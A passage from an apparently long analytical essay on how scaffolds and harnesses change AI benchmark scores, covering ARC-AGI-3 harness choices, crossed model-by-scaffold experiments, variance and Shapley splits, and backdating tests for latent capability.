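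Opus 5 also raised a problem that a ban on scaffolds cannot solve. The foundation had defined domain-specific overfitting to include training on games that resemble the benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic could therefore have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that this did not rule out a broader gain in reasoning. If Anthropic did train for such games, the human effort that the foundation wanted to keep out of the score went into the weights instead of a harness.

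### How far a scaffold could take Sol

Retained reasoning and compaction were modest additions compared with what others were building. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything it had observed, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public set this way. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with more reasoning effort and kept the better result, which accounts for part of the 95.35%.

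Sol's public-set score was 13.3% in the official loop, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings, and about 95% with a scaffold designed for these games. Each score comes from a wider set of permitted scaffolds than the one before, and the gains were so large that the first score was a poor guide to the last. Under Chollet's rule, the 38.3% is a fair measure of Sol but the 95% is not.

His rule concerns what a scaffold's designers knew and intended, not whether the scaffold supplies the solution. Even a harness made for ARC-AGI-3 can contribute very little. The foundation adapted OpenClaw, a general agent with memory and code execution, to play the games, and it scored 5.2% on the community leaderboard. A harness can also raise scores substantially while the model still does most of the problem-solving. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested two models on the public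 games in a harness with memory, then also let them write and reuse their own skills and tools. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 59.3% to 77.5%, and GPT-5.6 Terra from 25.9% to 38.2%. If the harness had been solving the games, the two models would have had similar scores.

### Two official scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it on the semi-private set in two ways. The Standard harness is the minimal loop, in which the model can carry forward only what it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context features that the model's own company provides, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort:

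| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost | Difference in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
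| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The adapter gave better results for less money at every effort setting. On the combinations of game and effort that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. The most successful Standard setting was also the cheapest, probably because a stuck agent keeps making moves, which adds to the cost, until it reaches the limit of five times the human number for each level. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in the foundation's current testing policy. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, while Astra's cheapest run cost about $315 per game.

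With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered, though scores this close to 100% leave little room for differences. In the Standard harness, reasoning effort changed scores by up to 45 points. Extra reasoning helps more when the model has to reconstruct the game on every turn.

The bottom row of the table doesn't fit this pattern, because in the Standard harness Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. The foundation's policy is to run each test once, so this could be chance. Or a model with no private space to reason in may reason in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. The same row suggests that retained reasoning doesn't explain all of the adapter's advantage, because the adapter still added 61.5 points with effort set to none, when there should be little private reasoning to retain.

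The foundation also ran Astra in a third setup, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code in a sandbox, a sealed-off area of a computer. Astra built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, and then wrote a model of how the patrols moved. The foundation treated the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, and kept them separate from the official results, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

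The foundation decided that the leaderboard would from then on show both the Standard and the Provider Adapter scores, each labeled. The Standard score is for comparing models under identical minimal conditions, and the foundation still believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter score shows how well a model does with the features its company designed for it.

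### A handicap removed or a tool added

Whether the adapter removes a handicap or adds a tool depends partly on which of its features accounts for the gap between the two harnesses. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, studied this gap for another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four public games. He started with the Standard harness and changed one feature at a time until it matched the adapter.

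| Old turns | Prompt invites the model to keep notes | Earlier reasoning returned | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarized | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarized | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarized | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summarizing old turns instead of dropping them recovered 86% of the gap without any of the hidden reasoning, and it needs no special feature from the model's provider. The figures are rough. Each is the mean of one counted run on each of four games, which Lencevicius chose partly because their published gap was large. On one game, two runs of the third setup scored 71 and 18, and the table uses the lower score. Using the higher one would raise that row's mean to about 50. The effect of summarizing is more reliable because it doesn't depend on that row.

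Lencevicius also ran a simpler experiment that helps explain why dropping history lowers scores so much. He gave a small OpenAI model a fact early in a task and asked for it later, after the fact had fallen out of the context window. The model answered correctly in all 200 cases when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 when it couldn't, which is about what guessing would give. ARC-AGI-3 is somewhere between these two conditions. An agent that has forgotten what a key does can press it again, but each press counts as a move, and the score falls with the square of the number of moves.

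There is a strong case that the adapter removes a handicap. It gives the model back only what the same weights wrote from the same observations, with no outside solver or human hint. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. The foundation's own argument about human testers also supports this view. It set the PRO-LONG result apart because the testers had no scratch pad, but people do remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The Standard harness put models in a position rather like that of Otto with his notebook, which no human tester was in.

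Deciding what to write in the notebook is a skill, and the Standard harness tests it. Astra did this well, inventing a compact shorthand in its visible notes to record where objects were, which controls moved them and what it planned to do next. The adapter makes this skill much less important, because software decides when to summarize and the server returns the reasoning automatically. This makes the adapter a fairer test of how well a model learns an unfamiliar game, but a worse test of how well it keeps its own records over a long task. The foundation's two scores roughly match these two abilities.

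### What the model added and what the harness added

On the semi-private set, replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness raised the best score from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 54.9 points. Moving Astra from the Standard harness to the adapter added another 37.2 points. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and so credited the new model with both gains. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits the site's own coverage did this too.

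This division of the gain between model and harness applies only at the best settings and only when the model is changed before the harness. At low effort, changing the harness raised Astra's score by 80.5 points. If Sol had moved to the adapter first, its score would presumably have risen, and the new model would have added less. Sol gained 25 points from similar settings on the public set, but that figure can't be used in place of a semi-private score.

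Comparisons over a longer period are also weaker because the Standard harness differs slightly from the loop that the foundation described at launch. The original prompt read, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The September 21 version, which Lencevicius tested, invites models to "include any context you want to carry forward" in the reply. Both versions preserve the visible reply, but the later one makes it much more obvious that the model can use it for notes. In Lencevicius's experiment, removing this invitation lowered the score by 27 points, or 13 if the disputed run is counted. The wording could therefore explain some of the rise from 0.50% in March to 62.7% in September. It is unlikely to explain most of it, since Lencevicius's model averaged only 9.2 in the Standard harness with the invitation included.

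The weights view explains the events of July well. Sol's weights did not change when OpenAI turned on two settings, and its official score was far below the limit of what it could do. In May, the foundation probably blamed the models for some forgetting that the loop had caused. The weights view also explains the large differences between models in the Standard harness, which gives too little help to account for a rise of more than 50 points.

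But the official score never measured the weights alone. The March leaderboard, supposedly free of harnesses, depended on a decision to discard reasoning and old moves, which affected some models more than others. The December 4 results in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) show this most clearly. In the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%. With their adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 97.5%, so the gap between those two models shrank from 20.5 points to 2.5. The system view easily accounts for this, since it doesn't assume that a model has a single score.

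## Experiments that swap models and scaffolds independently

Changing the harness in ARC-AGI-3 helped some models far more than others, which makes it hard to say how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the harness. Researchers can address this with a crossed experiment, in which they run every one of several models in every one of several scaffolds, on the same tasks and with the same limits, ideally more than once. They can then compare two models in the same scaffold, or two scaffolds with the same model.

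### Splitting scores into four parts

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran an experiment of this kind on medical tasks and analyzed it in the standard way. Let y(w, s, r) be the average score over all tasks in run r of weights w in scaffold s. Each score is a sum:

y(w, s, r) = μ + α(w) + β(s) + γ(w, s) + ε(w, s, r)

Here μ is the average of all scores in the experiment. The model effect α(w) is the model's average across scaffolds minus μ, and the scaffold effect β(s) is the scaffold's average across models minus μ. The interaction γ(w, s) is the average score of model w in scaffold s minus (μ + α(w) + β(s)). It is positive when a model does better in a scaffold than expected from their separate averages. The difference ε(w, s, r) is the score of run r minus the average for that model and scaffold, and is mostly luck.

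If every pair has the same number of runs, the squares add up as well:

SS(total) = SS(model) + SS(scaffold) + SS(interaction) + SS(runs)

SS(total) is the sum of (y − μ)² over all runs, and each part on the right is the sum of one squared term over all runs. Dividing a part by SS(total) gives its share of the variance.

Suppose two models have these scores in two scaffolds, and repeated runs always give the same result:

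| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Model B | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Average | 35 | 65 | 50 |

The model effects are −10 and +10, and the scaffold effects are −15 and +15. Adding them to the overall average predicts 25 and 55 for model A and 45 and 75 for model B. Each actual score differs from its prediction by 5 points, so SS(model) is 4 × 10² = 400, SS(scaffold) is 4 × 15² = 900 and SS(interaction) is 4 × 5² = 100. The model accounts for 29% of the variance, and the scaffold and the interaction together account for 71%.

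People often want to divide the credit for a single improvement instead, such as the rise from 20 for model A in scaffold 1 to 70 for model B in scaffold 2. Changing the model first adds 30 points, and changing the scaffold then adds 20. In the reverse order, the scaffold adds 40 points and the model adds only 10. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the gains of a joint effort, averages each component's contribution over the possible orders. It credits (30 + 10) / 2 = 20 points to the model and (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 to the scaffold.

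The two credits always add up to the whole gain, and both orders count equally. But the 20 points credited to the model come from the rule for dividing the gain, and no user would gain 20 points by changing models. Switching to model B would add 10 points for someone already using scaffold 2 and 30 for someone using scaffold 1.

If a more competent scaffold replaces scaffold 1, and model A scores 55 with it and model B scores 68, the model effects become ±5.75, the scaffold effects ±1.75 and the interactions ±0.75. The scaffold and the interaction together now account for only 10% of the variance, although both models and scaffold 2 are unchanged. Most of the original 71% was due to one weak scaffold in the sample.

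### Studies that found large effects

Gundlach and colleagues reached one of the strongest conclusions in favor of scaffolds, using data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. This public project typically runs each model in two scaffolds per benchmark, one general-purpose and one made for that benchmark. On CORE-Bench Hard, changing the scaffold could cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy about 100-fold. Because the price of a fixed level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, Gundlach and colleagues compare the largest savings to two years of progress in models. Changing the scaffold also substantially changed the models' ranking on most benchmarks, although the ranking largely held on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

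Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the scaffold or the model better predicted accuracy. The benchmark and the price of a run together accounted for about half of the variation in accuracy. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding that of the model. But better models usually cost more, so holding price fixed removes part of their advantage from the comparison. Most of the scaffolds also ran on only one benchmark, so the data cannot show whether those scaffolds are good in general or only suit the benchmark they were designed for, a problem that Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge.

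Zhang and colleagues claim more broadly that on long tasks the scaffold often matters at least as much as the choice among comparable frontier models. They cite o4-mini, whose scores with two scaffolds on the same leaderboard differ by nearly 48 points. They also compare six leading models on SWE-bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks. In one standard scaffold, the six models scored within 4.9 points of each other, while moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points. These examples are a good reason for caution when comparing scores from different scaffolds, but they are less useful for estimating the typical effect because they were selected for their large gaps.

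Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, avoided that problem by registering his predictions before he collected the data. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant, many of which require searching the web or reading files. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The planner-actor-rater scaffold gives the model three roles in turn, and the planner-executor scaffold has it write a complete plan before it can use any tools. These are the percentages correct on the 86 harder questions, known as Level 2, leaving out runs that a software fault ended:

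| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Changing only the scaffold raised Opus's score by 28 points, and a different model ranked first on each scaffold. A statistical test also gave clear evidence that the scaffold's effect depended on the model.

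The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs lost to a fault that affected only Claude models, and only in the two planning scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, the gap falls to 14 points. That is probably too low, since the fault had nothing to do with the quality of the answers, but 28 may be too high if the fault mostly affected difficult questions. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor, so comparisons with it measure the combined effect of the loop and the tools, as Starace says. Only the two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus's scores with them differed by 1 point.

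### Studies that found small effects

On software tasks, several experiments found that scaffolds made little difference to the average score. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, then ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the remaining 642. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The best and worst scaffolds were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7%, the scaffold 0.3% and their interaction 0.4%. Most of the rest was variation between runs on the same task.

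A much larger project supports the same conclusion. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three trials each. They ran every model both in Terminus-2, a scaffold that works with models from any company, and in its developer's own scaffold. After they adjusted for each benchmark's difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds.

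*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether a company's own scaffold gets more out of its model than a neutral one, using 80 private or recent programming tasks that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in the neutral scaffold, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one. These differences of 1.25 points in opposite directions do not prove that the scaffolds are equally good, because the 95% interval for the Opus difference extends from 10 points in favor of the neutral scaffold to 7.5 points in favor of Anthropic's.

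The small average difference for Opus also combines two larger differences that nearly cancel out. Anthropic's scaffold trailed by 9.0 points on 61 tasks from real code repositories but led by 23.7 points on 19 programming-contest problems. Weighted by the number of tasks, these results average to the overall deficit of about 1.25 points. With equal numbers of each kind of task, Anthropic's scaffold would have led by about 7 points. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so the pattern needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

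*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, found that success rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds and by 4 to 10 points between the two models in any one scaffold. Token use differed up to 40-fold between scaffolds. How a run failed depended more on the scaffold. With either model, Goose tended to stop when it got stuck, OpenHands often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time.

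Fifty tasks are too few to distinguish most of these differences from luck, and few studies measure how much results vary by luck. Liu and Han measured this by rerunning systems unchanged. On 45 difficult software tasks, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. The files edited on a task differed about as much after switching scaffolds as after a rerun, and more after switching models. On tasks like these, with three mature scaffolds, the model seems to determine most of what happens.

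They also found a likely cause for OpenCode's poor results with one model, Qwen3.8-27B. In 34 of its runs, a response hit the length limit and OpenCode did not ask the model to continue. All but one of those runs failed. Claude Code did ask the model to continue. An interaction between model and scaffold can therefore arise simply because the model writes long responses and the scaffold doesn't prompt it to finish them.

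### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they calculate shares of different things. The 0.3% in Dan and colleagues' study is a share of the variation between individual attempts at individual tasks, most of which comes from differences in task difficulty and from luck. In their medical experiment, Wang and colleagues first averaged each run over all its tasks, which removes most of that variation. They ran five models in five scaffolds three times each, and found that the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between them for 12%, and repeated runs for 18%. If tasks and luck are left out, the scaffold and interaction together account for 29% of the remaining variance in the medical experiment and 20% in Dan and colleagues' study.

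The choice of models and scaffolds probably matters even more. Splitting the variance of Starace's Level 2 averages, using the scores in the table above, gives very different answers depending on which rows and columns stay in:

| Scores included | Model | Scaffold and interaction |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, all three scaffolds | 75% | 25% |
| All five models, without ReAct | 87% | 13% |
| Without Haiku, all three scaffolds | 24% | 76% |
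| Without Haiku or ReAct | 62% | 38% |

In the same study, the share attributed to the scaffold and interaction together can be 13% or 76%, depending on which models and scaffolds are included. Haiku is much weaker than the other models, so including it makes the choice of model look decisive, while the choice of scaffold looks important if ReAct is included, because it is the weakest scaffold for most of the models.

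The same problem affects Shi and colleagues' ratio of 5.2. Their models ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, which guarantees a large spread, while their four scaffolds were all serious products or research tools. Their experiment was only partly crossed. Codex never ran a Claude model and Claude Code never ran a GPT model, so those two scaffolds can be compared only indirectly, through Terminus-2. Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to models of similar strength, which makes the model's share small almost by design. They say a crossed experiment would refute them if changing among such models caused more variance on long tasks than changing the harness. With Haiku left out, Starace's data support their claim if ReAct counts as a fair scaffold and contradict it otherwise.

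How well a scaffold is connected to a benchmark can greatly affect its score. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Comparing the minimal version with a well-connected rival would show a scaffold effect of about 50 points, mostly due to the poor connection. Mature scaffolds have fewer faults of this kind left to fix. In another study that Liu and Han cite, 35 successive releases of one harness produced no significant gain with a fixed model, though they nearly doubled token use.

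In the medical experiment, the scaffolds mostly affected whether a model gave an answer, and had much less effect on how good the answer was. On the two types of task that ask for an answer, the share of runs that gave one differed between scaffolds by as much as 54 percentage points. One scaffold running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran out of time on 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations. On the questions that a model answered in every scaffold, its average scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. This is good evidence, at least for these tasks, for the weights view's description of scaffolds as obstacles.

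Studies that measure cost often report larger scaffold effects than studies that measure accuracy. In Liu and Han's test with GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference small enough to be chance, but each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code. On a small enough budget, the more expensive scaffold would solve fewer tasks.

Token counts exaggerate some of these differences. Companies charge much less for text that the model has recently processed, which includes most of the history that an agent sends back at every step. Scaffolds also count this repeated text differently. Arjmandi withdrew his first cost figures because his software had counted it twice for the neutral scaffold. The correction lowered his ratio for Opus from 2.6 to between 1.3 and 1.6. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes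 of their 40-fold gap. They did not convert the gap into prices, so the difference in money may be much smaller.

### Whether stronger models need less scaffold

If better models can manage their own work, scaffold effects should shrink as models improve. Starace registered this prediction, and his results matched it on the easier GAIA questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and he concluded that scaffolds do not necessarily matter less to stronger models.

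In his data, the two planning scaffolds, which had the same tools, differ on the harder questions by 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. The gaps for Gemini and GPT-5.5 are 11 and 4. These results suggest that, among the Claude models, the scores of the stronger ones depended much less on how the scaffold organized planning. The move to ReAct did hurt Opus, but it changed the tools as well as the loop.

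Results from software tasks also tend to support the prediction. Inkling, the weakest of the three models in Dan and colleagues' experiment, had by far the largest spread. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on 58 chains of requests and found that none of three fuller scaffolds improved on mini-swe-agent for any of four models. The differences ranged from zero for GPT-5.6 in OpenHands to a loss of 29.3 points for GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex. The large loss may reflect a mismatch between model and scaffold as much as the model's weakness, since OpenAI built Codex for its own models.

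Stronger evidence comes from Liu and Han's tests of Claude models. On the 45 difficult tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-swe-agent and 38 in OpenCode. When they ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, removing the file-editing tools, removing the command line or going back to a release from a year earlier changed the number of tasks solved by at most one. Opus still failed about a fifth of the tasks, so a better scaffold could have raised the score.

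In other cases, the gap shrinks partly because it is measured in percentage points. A model that solves 96% of tasks in a poor scaffold can gain at most 4 points from a better one. In Dan and colleagues' results, Kimi K3 failed on 4.0% of tasks in its worst scaffold and 2.3% in its best, while Inkling failed on 15.9% and 8.4%. Kimi K3 therefore failed 1.7 times as often in its worst scaffold as in its best, and Inkling 1.9 times as often, though the difference in points was more than four times as large for Inkling.

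On other tasks, stronger models can lose more when part of the scaffold is removed. Wang and colleagues built a scaffold whose parts they could switch off, and deliberately limited how much text the model could receive at each step. On long browser tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 0.44 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.18. Without summaries of old history, both fell almost to zero, so Qwen lost more. Removing a tool for keeping a plan had no clear effect on Qwen's score but reduced GPT-OSS's almost to zero, because it stopped working on the tasks much sooner. Even GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that preserved more of its history.

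These results are consistent with one another if scaffolds both guide how a model works, through prescribed plans or special editing tools, and give it access to information and enough memory of what it has already done. Stronger models seem to need less of the guidance, but they still need the information and memory, which better weights cannot supply. The evidence is only suggestive, since none of these experiments varied the two jobs separately across a wide range of model strengths.

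### What a share of variance cannot settle

A share of variance measures how much differences in one factor contribute to differences in scores within a particular sample, not how much the factor contributes to the scores themselves. If every field on a farm is 100 meters wide and the fields vary only in length, length explains all of the variance in their areas, even though each field's area depends just as much on its width. Similarly, no model in Dan and colleagues' experiment could have solved any task without the ability to change files, but that ability contributed nothing to the scaffold's 0.3% share of the variance because all three scaffolds provided it.

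Comparing each system with nothing at all does not help, because neither weights without a scaffold nor an ordinary scaffold without a model can solve any tasks. The Shapley value would therefore split every system's score equally between the model and the scaffold, whether the scaffold was a plain loop or the chess engine that makes every move for the model. For model B's 70 points in scaffold 2, it would give 35 to each.

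Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that a good match between model and scaffold is useful information for someone choosing a complete system but a source of error for someone ranking models. They calculated the reliability of both kinds of ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and others from Harbor. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, and between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models.

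Adding tasks does little to improve the model rankings. With unlimited tasks and n scaffolds, reliability can rise no higher than

V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction) / n)

where V(model) is the variance of the models' true average performance and V(interaction) is the variance due to particular pairings. If the two are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.91 with ten. Most benchmarks on the leaderboard had only two. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test based on scientific work, compared four models in Claude Code and Codex and found that neither scaffold was consistently better, so an average over those two would leave much of the interaction in the ranking.

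Under Hardy and colleagues' distinction, a researcher has to choose between models and systems before deciding whether the interaction is signal or error, so the choice cannot be based on the size of the interaction. Both views are also consistent with every number in the original two-by-two table. If S contains both scaffolds, C is 60 for model A and 70 for model B, while under the system view there are four systems with four different capabilities. Replacing scaffold 1 with the more competent one cuts the combined share of the scaffold and interaction from 71% to 10%, but C is still 60 and 70.

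## Whether a scaffolding discovery is a jump or a late measurement

Crossed experiments compare models and scaffolds at one moment, but forecasters need to know how capability changes over time. In the invented case, Model 1 appears in January and solves 20% of a set of programming tasks. A new scaffold in July raises the same weights' score to 55%. Suppose Model 2 appears in September and solves 45% of the tasks with the January scaffold and 75% with the July one. These four scores fit at least three accounts of how capability changed that year.

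| Line | January | July | September | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System: the best system anyone can run | 20% | 55% | 75% | July, 35 points |
| Weights: the newest model in the best scaffold known by September | 55% | 55% | 75% | September, 20 points |
| Fixed protocol: the newest model in the January scaffold | 20% | 20% | 45% | September, 25 points |

The system line makes its largest jump of the year in July, even though nobody trained anything that month. On the weights line, people learned in July that January's score had been 35 points too low. The fixed-protocol line stays flat in July because only new weights can move it.

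Suppose another scaffold, in December, raises Model 1 to 60% and Model 2 to 90%. The system line gains a December point at 90%, and its earlier points stay where they were. The fixed-protocol line doesn't change. But on the weights line, the January value rises from 55% to 60% and the September value from 75% to 90%, so the September step grows retroactively from 20 percentage points to 30.

Later revisions can also shrink a step. If the December scaffold had raised Model 1's score to 85%, the September step would have fallen to 5 points. Each point on the weights line is a lower bound on C, the best score in any admissible scaffold, but subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a lower bound on the difference in C. A claim that Model 2 is 20 points more capable than Model 1 therefore needs a date, like an economic growth figure that may later be revised.

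Real scores show how much the choice of line can matter. Guo and colleagues report that SWE-bench Verified scores in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code, rose 24 points, from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 66.4% in a fuller scaffold, OpenHands, according to leaderboard figures in Hu, Zhang and colleagues' *Beyond the Model* (2026). Opus 4.5 scored 77.6% in OpenHands, so the step there was only 11 points. The comparison is rough because the two OpenHands runs may have used different versions and budgets. Still, more than half of the apparent progress between the models came from testing both in a scaffold that limited the older one's score.

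### Running a new scaffold on old weights

A backdating test can show how long an ability had been possible before anyone built the scaffold for it. Testers run the July scaffold on weights older than Model 1, with the same tasks and inference budget.

Suppose Model 0, a year older than Model 1, solves 10% of the tasks in the January scaffold. If the July scaffold raises that to 45%, the ability was latent for at least a year before Model 1 existed, and Model 1's training had little to do with the July gain. If Model 0 stays at 10%, later training probably supplied something the scaffold depends on. In that case the discovery wasn't long overdue, because an engineer who tried the same scaffold a year earlier would have seen no improvement.

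A gain on old weights is stronger evidence than no gain, since Model 0 might fail only because its context window is too small or it has never seen the scaffold's format for tool requests. A tester should try to fix such problems before concluding that Model 0 lacks the ability.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test in the original paper on chain-of-thought prompting, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, but compared models by size instead of date. They put a few solved problems in the prompt, with the reasoning written out, and tested models with 350 million to 540 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They found gains only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. The largest model, Google's PaLM 540B, solved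 57% of grade-school math problems with the method, up from 18% without it.

Longer output alone did not explain the gains. Wei and colleagues found that models did about as well as with an ordinary prompt when they wrote a row of dots before answering, or when they wrote their reasoning after the answer. The large models were using the steps to reach their answers, and they had apparently gained that ability from training at a large scale.

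But once a model was large enough, the ability could go unnoticed. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that a model didn't need solved examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score of an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of arithmetic problems. The phrase also helped the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in May 2020. At least some of this ability had therefore been latent for more than a year and a half when Wei and colleagues published in January 2022. The line for the system's capability jumps in 2022, but part of that jump belongs in 2020 on the line for the weights.

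Hu and colleagues ran something close to a backdating test for current coding agents. They ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models, from weak to strong, in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a fuller scaffold. On 300 bug repairs from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped R1 very little, V3 and V3.1 more, and V4-Pro by less than a point.

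The pattern was different on two benchmarks with larger and more open-ended tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a whole program from scratch after studying how the original behaves. Only the latest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better on it in OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1.

For bug repair, much of the ability that OpenCode brought out was already in older models' weights, and later models could do without the scaffold. For rebuilding programs, training seems to have added something the older models lacked. A gain from the same scaffold can therefore be a late measurement on one kind of task and depend on recent training on another. Hu and colleagues used only 70 ProgramBench tasks for this comparison and cut the step limit from 1,000 to 300, which may have hurt slower models. They also turned off the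 models' reasoning modes, so the turning points could come earlier or later in normal use.

Other researchers have moved a finished scaffold to models it was not designed for. *MemoHarness* (2026) describes a scaffold found by searching with GPT-5.3-Codex. That scaffold improved all six other models tried on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with gains from 4 points for GPT-4.1 to 23 for GLM-5. In *Harness^2* (2026), a scaffold refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash raised GLM-5's coding score from 58.5 to 75.8, but added only 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.3 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gains that carry over to other models can't come entirely from fitting a scaffold to one model. But they don't consistently rise or fall with a model's age. GPT-4.1 is almost a year older than GPT-5.3-Codex, and its small gain could mean either that it lacked something the scaffold needed or that its original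 setup already suited it.

Another way to look for latent ability is to give the same weights more attempts with the old scaffold. If Model 1 could already solve 55% of the tasks at least once in 64 attempts with the January scaffold, the July scaffold may only have made existing successes more reliable. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) calls this elicitation, and uses "expansion" for cases where a scaffold solves tasks that the old one never solved.

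On LawBench, where a model predicts the criminal charges in a legal case, the gain from an optimized scaffold was mostly elicitation. GPT-OSS-20B with its original scaffold solved 53 of 100 tasks at least once in 64 attempts. With the optimized scaffold, it solved 49 of those 53 and 7 others. Its average success rate on a single attempt rose by 25 points, and 21 of those points came from the 49 tasks it solved with both scaffolds.

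It is easier to find cases where a new scaffold expands what the system can do when the scaffold controls what information the model sees. One question in Kim and colleagues' tests was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and missed the relevant article in all 128 runs. The new scaffold searched for the name it had just found, reached the article in 125 runs and answered correctly in 122. More attempts with the original scaffold would hardly have helped, although the model could answer with the same weights once it had the article.

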